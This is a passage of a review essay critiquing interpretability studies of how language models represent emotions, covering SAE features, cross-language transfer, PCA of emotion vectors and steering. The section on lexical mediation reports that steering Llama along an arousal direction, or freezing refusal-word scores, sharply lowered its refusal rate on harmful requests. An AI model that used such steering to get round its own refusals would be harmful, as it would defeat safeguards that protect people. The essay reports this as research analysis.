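A control could separate the two explanations. Researchers would choose 26 topics unrelated to emotion, such as tools, weather and furniture, and select features from those topics' word associations in the same way. If features from the emotion lists predicted valence better than equally common features from the other topics, the selection would have captured something specific to emotion. If not, the emotion-list features would still predict valence, but there would be no reason to call them emotion features.

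The finding that a small set of features does as well as the full set also calls for caution. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but their test did not pair scores from the same SAE. Scores probably differ a lot between layers, which can hide a small but consistent gap between the feature sets. Comparing the sets within each SAE would be more sensitive. The ten seeds add little evidence here because they repeat the training on the same words.

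### From one language to the other

Wu and colleagues also trained the predictor on one language and tested it on the other, using words that occur in both sets of ratings. It still worked, though less well than when trained and tested on the same language. They think this reflects a mixture of universal and culture-specific aspects of emotion.

The cross-language result is good evidence that the models use some of the same features for English and Chinese words. It is less clear whether the two languages share a general feature for pleasantness. For example, a model might have a feature for dogs that activates on both "dog" and 狗. A predictor trained on the English ratings could learn to associate that feature with pleasantness and then predict a high rating for 狗, even if the model had no shared representation of pleasantness.

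A stricter test would keep translations of the test words out of the training data. If the English training words did not include "dog", the predictor could rate 狗 correctly only by using features that 狗 shares with other pleasant words. The methods section does not describe this step.

The overlap between the English and Chinese spaces is similarly ambiguous. In Llama's wide SAE at layer 7, the spaces share 6,991 features, about four times as many as two random sets of the same sizes would share. But features that activate on many kinds of words would be in both spaces for almost any topic. Wu and colleagues also report the overlap for each emotion. In Gemma's narrow SAE at layer 9, an English emotion and its Chinese counterpart share 485 features on average, out of 1,277 for English and 1,353 for Chinese. Mismatched pairs, such as English fear and Chinese joy, would be a useful comparison.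 If they shared nearly as many features, we could learn little about particular emotions from the overlap.

The drop in accuracy between languages may also have causes other than culture. English and Chinese speakers rate some translated words differently, partly because of loose translations and noise in the ratings. If the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.80, a predictor that reproduced the English ratings perfectly would score only 0.80 on the Chinese ones. The Gemma SAEs may also represent Chinese less accurately than English. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs performed worst on multilingual text, probably because the training data were mostly English.

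### Changing the tone of the output

The steering experiment changes the models' internal activity instead of reading it. For each emotion, Wu and colleagues looked for patterns in the feature vectors of up to ten selected words and chose the strongest features, about 40 for Gemma and four for Llama. They added up the directions of these features, multiplied the sum by a steering factor, and added the result to the activity at one layer while the model wrote a sentence around each of 400 neutral words. An automatic classifier judged most unsteered sentences to be neutral. As the steering factor rose from 0 to 20, the classifier's score for the intended emotion rose for all six emotions tested. This is causal evidence that the chosen directions affect the output, but it does not support the maps, because the method uses neither the map positions nor the distances between emotions. Directions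 taken from words such as "terror" might also just make similar words more likely, and the classifier could respond to those words. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* reduces this problem by studying emotional expression with input texts that contain no emotion words. Human judges would check tone better than a classifier, and Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues collected more than 7,000 ratings of steered text from 190 people. Wu and colleagues' examples of longer answers are mixed. Gemma called a moving painting an insult when steered towards anger, but a Chinese answer steered towards confusion described loneliness.

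## Do methods not trained to separate the categories find the same dimensions?

Most studies that have looked for valence find it, whether or not they use an encoder trained to separate emotion categories. Arousal appears less consistently: it can be a clear second axis when the list of emotions is long, but it weakens or disappears with a short list or in earlier layers. All of these studies use labels to some extent, so the stage at which they use them matters.

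### Averages instead of an encoder

PCA of the category averages is the simplest substitute for a contrastive encoder. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, a total of 205,200 stories. They averaged the model's internal activity over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, which left one vector per emotion. Finally, they removed from these vectors the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral text.

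The first principal component of these vectors runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second runs from serene and reflective states to angry or playful ones. For 45 of the emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues could compare the components with ratings that the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

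The method found the components without using the human ratings. The labels determined what the stories were about and which stories to average, but nothing in the method pushed the averages apart. The comparison also treats each emotion as one data point, so it avoids the inflated sample size of a test on thousands of words from 26 categories. The 45 emotions still aren't fully independent, because some are close in meaning.

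The first two components account for about 27% and 14% of the variance between emotion averages. These shares don't include variation within each emotion, which averaging removed. Almost 60% of the variance between the averages lies in the remaining components.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis with the base version of Gemma-2-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories, and Gemma only read them. At layer 31 of 46, the correlations were 0.72 for valence (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.85) and 0.67 for arousal (0.48 to 0.80). The intervals are wide enough to include both Claude results.

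The second component does not seem to be another form of valence. Its correlation was −0.02 with valence ratings and 0.24 with how extreme an emotion's valence is in either direction, so extremity explains only about 6% of its variance. The U-shaped relation between valence and arousal could therefore account for only a small part of this component.

Even so, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the result depends on the choice of emotions and layer. The result for valence was much more stable. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between arousal and the second component fell to 0.43, and in about two thirds of the sets arousal no longer corresponded to that component. In the layers before 27, the correlation changed sign from one layer to another.

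The choice of stories may matter too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben et al., 2026) tested two other models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on two sets of stories. According to Hollowell's summary, the highest arousal correlations were 0.17 to 0.21 using one set and 0.41 to 0.45 using the other.

Hollowell also checked whether the arrangement of the emotion vectors reappears in text that Claude did not write. For every pair of emotions, the check compared the cosine between their vectors with how closely their activations rose and fell together across 831,703 tokens. The two measures had a correlation of 0.907. Much of this agreement may be automatic, however. Let u and v be two emotion vectors of length 1 and x the model's activity at a token. If x varies equally in all directions, then

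corr(u·x, v·x) = u·v

whatever the text is about. Real activity does not vary equally in all directions, but vectors that point almost the same way will still rise and fall together on nearly any text. A useful baseline would be the same comparison on text without emotional content.

### Fitting the axes to ratings

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, started with PCA but then used ratings to choose the axes. They studied Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Their inputs came from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity at the last token of its comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments.

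They then asked each model to rate the names of the 27 emotions for valence and arousal, and used ridge regression to predict these ratings from the principal components. Ridge regression chooses the weights β that minimise

‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

Z holds the emotions' positions on the components, y holds the ratings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The weights define one direction for valence and another for arousal, which Sun and colleagues then made perpendicular.

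In Llama, the first component alone had a correlation of up to 0.89 with the model's valence ratings, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Both were calculated on the same 27 emotions used to fit the weights, so they are partly a product of the fitting. With ten components and a small λ, for example, the regression could reach a correlation of about 0.62 even with random ratings.

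The fitting also makes it harder to interpret the circle of emotions that Sun and colleagues found in this plane. Each emotion's valence coordinate is the regression's prediction of the model's own valence rating, apart from a change of scale. The arousal coordinate is much the same, except for the step that makes the axes perpendicular. When the fit is this close, the plot mostly reproduces the model's ratings, so if the ratings form a circle, the plot will too.

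A separate test used 44,728 English words from NRC-VAD, a set of human ratings. Sun and colleagues projected Llama's activity for each word onto the two directions. The projections correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so they explain about half of the variance in the valence ratings and about 5% in the arousal ratings. This test is much stronger evidence than the fit to 27 emotions, because nearly all of these words were new to the regression.

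Hollowell's results help explain why Sun and colleagues found no single component for arousal. With 27 emotions, Gemma's arousal axis usually split across several components too. When Hollowell combined several components in a supervised fit, the correlation with arousal rose to 0.89, close to the 0.87 for Llama. Information about arousal can therefore be present even when PCA does not give it its own axis.

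### Distances between emotions

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used distances between emotions instead of averages. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments. For each model, they kept the comments it classified correctly, which were 14% to 21% of the total. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's activity to tell each pair of emotions apart, and used its accuracy on test comments as the distance between the two.

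Choi and Weber train classifiers on the labels, but only to measure how separable each pair of emotions already is. Classical multidimensional scaling then produces the map by placing the emotions so that the distances between them match the measured distances as closely as possible. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold with cosine distance, which requires no classifier.

They compared the two-dimensional maps with ANEW, an older set of human ratings that covers 17 of the GoEmotions categories. After rotating and scaling each map to fit the ratings, they shuffled the emotion names 2,000 times to see how often chance gave an equally good fit. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of LLaMA's 80. At a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about two significant layers each in Gemma and Mistral and four in LLaMA, although neighbouring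 layers are not independent.

The test scores valence and arousal together, so a map that contained only valence could pass it. The maps also leave out most of the structure in the distances. Gemma's classifiers were more than 90% accurate on average in every layer, so most emotions were about equally easy to tell apart. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the variation is spread over, was about 17 for the 20 emotions, compared with 19 for 20 points at exactly equal distances. By this measure, Gemma's emotions are almost equally spaced, and their resemblance to human ratings comes from small departures from equal spacing.

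In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) mapped the emotional course of short stories. After each sentence, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate the story so far for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They also recorded the model's activity at the end of each sentence without asking about emotion. They made separate UMAP maps of the answers and the activity. The emotion labels influence the maps through the questions and the choice of sentences, because each map was fitted to the sentences that scored highest for each emotion.

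On the map of answers, distances between the six emotions correlated at 0.93 with distances in the Russell and Mehrabian ratings. Distances on the answer map and the activity map correlated at 0.92. If all the comparisons use the same 15 pairs of emotions, the activity map's distances must therefore correlate with those in the ratings at 0.71 or higher.

Six emotions are too few to tell valence and arousal apart with much confidence. The maps from Bigelow and colleagues separate happiness and surprise from the other four emotions. Eight of the 15 distances are between these two groups, so a map with no information about arousal could match the human distances fairly well. The answer and activity maps also correlated at 0.71 for a set of arbitrary concepts chosen because they should have no clear structure, which is a more demanding baseline than zero.

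### Naming the axes by eye

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) examines the activity of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral on neutral sentences and synthetic rewrites that express chosen emotions. The researchers averaged each model's activity over a sentence, centred the results and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the same directions as PCA. SVD does not use the labels, but the rewrites were designed to differ in emotion, so emotion was likely to dominate the leading directions.

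Reichman and colleagues interpreted the first component as valence, the second as dominance (a sense of control) and the fourth as arousal. They chose these names from the order of the emotions along each component, without calculating correlations with human ratings. The first two components both have happiness and surprise at one end, with anger and fear at the other end of the first and fear and sadness at the other end of the second. Both could reflect valence, and ratings of dominance would be needed to support the second name.

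They also tested the synthetic emotion space on eight collections of human-written text, including tweets, German plays and Hindi stories. The collections cover six languages (English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French), although the abstract gives the number as five. The average position of each emotion in the real texts pointed in much the same direction as its synthetic counterpart, with mean cosines of 0.84 to 0.93.

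Distances between emotions transferred less well. In the instruction-tuned OLMo model, distortion was very high in about half of the layers on average. Classifiers usually recovered some emotional information, but on the English and Spanish tweets in the EmoEvent collection, accuracy in four of the five models was only 11%, no better than guessing among nine emotions. The results suggest that some emotional information is shared across languages, but they are weak evidence that valence and arousal organise it everywhere.

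### How strong are valence and arousal?

| Study | Where labels or ratings enter | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Emotion names determine the stories and group them | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Same design, with a different model reading the stories | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Sun and colleagues | People's labels group the comments; the model's ratings set the axes | 0.71 | 0.23 |
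| Choi and Weber | People's labels group the comments and train the pairwise classifiers | Joint test only | Joint test only |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Questions name six emotions; the answers select sentences | 0.93 for joint distances | 0.93 for joint distances |
| Reichman and colleagues | Target emotions guide the rewrites; researchers name the axes | No correlation | No correlation |

The valence correlations in the first three rows are similar even though the studies used different models and inputs. The arousal correlations differ much more, probably mainly because of the choice of words. The first two studies compared 45 emotion words, including states as different as calm and rage. Sun and colleagues tested tens of thousands of ordinary words with an axis fitted to only 27 emotion names. An axis that separates "excitement" from "relief" may not measure arousal well for words like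 "knife" or "library".

Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on context, which isolated words lack. Noise in the ratings may contribute, but it is unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.23, because the limit for the ratings by Warriner and colleagues is 0.83.

The choice of human ratings also changes the result. Hollowell's second component correlated with arousal at 0.67 using the Russell and Mehrabian ratings, 0.64 using NRC-VAD and 0.50 using the ratings by Warriner and colleagues. The sets cover different numbers of emotions, so these differences do not show which ratings are best.

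### Could word statistics explain the dimensions?

Pleasant words tend to occur near other pleasant words in the text a model is trained on. The model could learn a valence axis from this pattern alone, without processing what a passage means. Hollowell cites Hollis and Westbury (2016), who found valence, but not arousal, among the leading components of static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context.

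Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might reveal the same structure they found in their emotion vectors. They treated this structure mainly as a check that the vectors were sensible.

Hollowell tested this explanation by replacing Gemma's internal activity with its static token embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before the first layer processes them. The rest of the analysis stayed the same. This removed any effect of word order and context, leaving only the stories' vocabulary. In a check of 300 stories, none contained the name of its own emotion, so the result probably comes from other words associated with the emotion.

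Before the first layer, the correlation with valence was 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. These correlations explain 23% and 52% of the variance in the ratings. Many of the similarities between emotions were also present before the first layer. The cosine between "afraid" and "scared", for example, was 0.96 there and 0.99 at layer 31. Vocabulary can therefore account for a substantial part of the valence result, and later processing strengthens the correlation.

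For arousal, the correlation was only 0.18 in the static embeddings, compared with 0.67 at layer 31. The 0.18 covers only the second component, so Hollowell's conclusion that the network has to build its own representation of arousal is too strong. At layer 26, the second component alone had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal, but the second and third together reached 0.71. The static embeddings might also contain arousal information spread over several components. Fitting arousal to several of those components and testing the fit on held-out emotions would show whether they do.

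Sofroniew and colleagues provide better evidence that context matters. They gave Claude messages that differed only in the dose of a painkiller the user had taken. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg. Static embeddings of the digits 1 and 8 could hardly explain this, since the danger depends on the rest of the message. The experiment shows that an emotion vector responds to the meaning of a situation, but it does not test where the valence and arousal axes came from.

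A broader version of the word-statistics explanation is that the model learns the dimensions from patterns in human writing, including patterns across whole situations and stories. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post about the work by Bigelow and colleagues, offers this explanation, in which the model reproduces the geometry of human emotions because emotional humans wrote its training text. This is plausible and compatible with the painkiller experiment. Comparing more models trained on human text could not rule it out.

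### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues propose a different role for words, lexical mediation, to explain why adding an emotion direction to a model's activity changes its behaviour. Refusals often begin with words such as "I can't", and compliant answers with "Here". If these words have different positions along the valence and arousal directions, moving the activity along either direction changes which opening words the model is likely to produce, and the rest of the answer follows from them.

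Moderate steering towards higher arousal reduced Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 86.5% to 59.5%. Another experiment used no steering and instead froze the scores of 21 words typical of refusal or compliance at their values for the first word of the answer. The refusal rate fell to 26.0%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. Random words are a weak control, because most of them are unlikely at every step and freezing their scores changes little. Common words with no special connection to refusal would be a better comparison.

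The reported average positions of refusal and compliance words differ by about 0.023 in valence but only about 0.007 in arousal, yet steering along arousal controlled refusal more consistently. Sun and colleagues also report an angle of 256 degrees between the two groups, which does not fit these averages because it would make arousal the larger difference.

Lexical mediation is one way an emotion direction could affect refusal without the model being in anything like an emotional state. It does not explain why emotion vectors have a valence axis, since it could be true whether the axis came from vocabulary alone or from more complex processing.

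Other steering experiments give more direct evidence that the directions carry emotional meaning. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama along the valence direction, an automatic scorer's valence rating of the output rose by 0.75 or fell by 0.73 on a five-point scale. Steering along arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50 or lowered it by 0.16, with little change in valence. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering towards one emotion also changed the model's ratings of others. These side effects correlated with distances on their map (0.65), so the distances resembled human ratings and also predicted the effects of steering to some extent.

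### What agreement adds to a supervised map

These studies make it unlikely that valence appears in the emotion maps by Wu and colleagues only because of the contrastive loss. PCA of averages finds valence without pushing categories apart, and valence also appears in models from other families. The evidence is weaker for arousal. Wu and colleagues used 26 emotions, about the number at which Hollowell's arousal axis became unreliable, and layers a quarter of the way through the models. In the first quarter of Gemma-2-27B, the average correlation was 0.47 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. A clear arousal dimension on an early-layer map of 26 emotions could therefore depend on how the encoder combined information from several directions or arranged the categories.

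Agreement about valence does not validate the other distances on a supervised map. None of these studies compares its own distances with those on the CEBRA maps.

The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Sofroniew and colleagues, Hollowell, and Bigelow and colleagues all used the Russell and Mehrabian ratings. Sun and colleagues and Choi and Weber both took their inputs from GoEmotions, and Reichman and colleagues used it as a test set. Wu and colleagues followed a list of emotions by Alan Cowen, who co-created GoEmotions. Several studies examined closely related Llama or Gemma models.

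Using a different set of ratings only partly helps. ANEW, NRC-VAD and the ratings by Warriner and colleagues come from different projects, but in all of them people rated English words on the same few scales. If those scales leave out an important part of emotion, every comparison will too. Russell and Mehrabian also collected ratings of dominance, but neither Anthropic's study nor Hollowell's replication tested that dimension.
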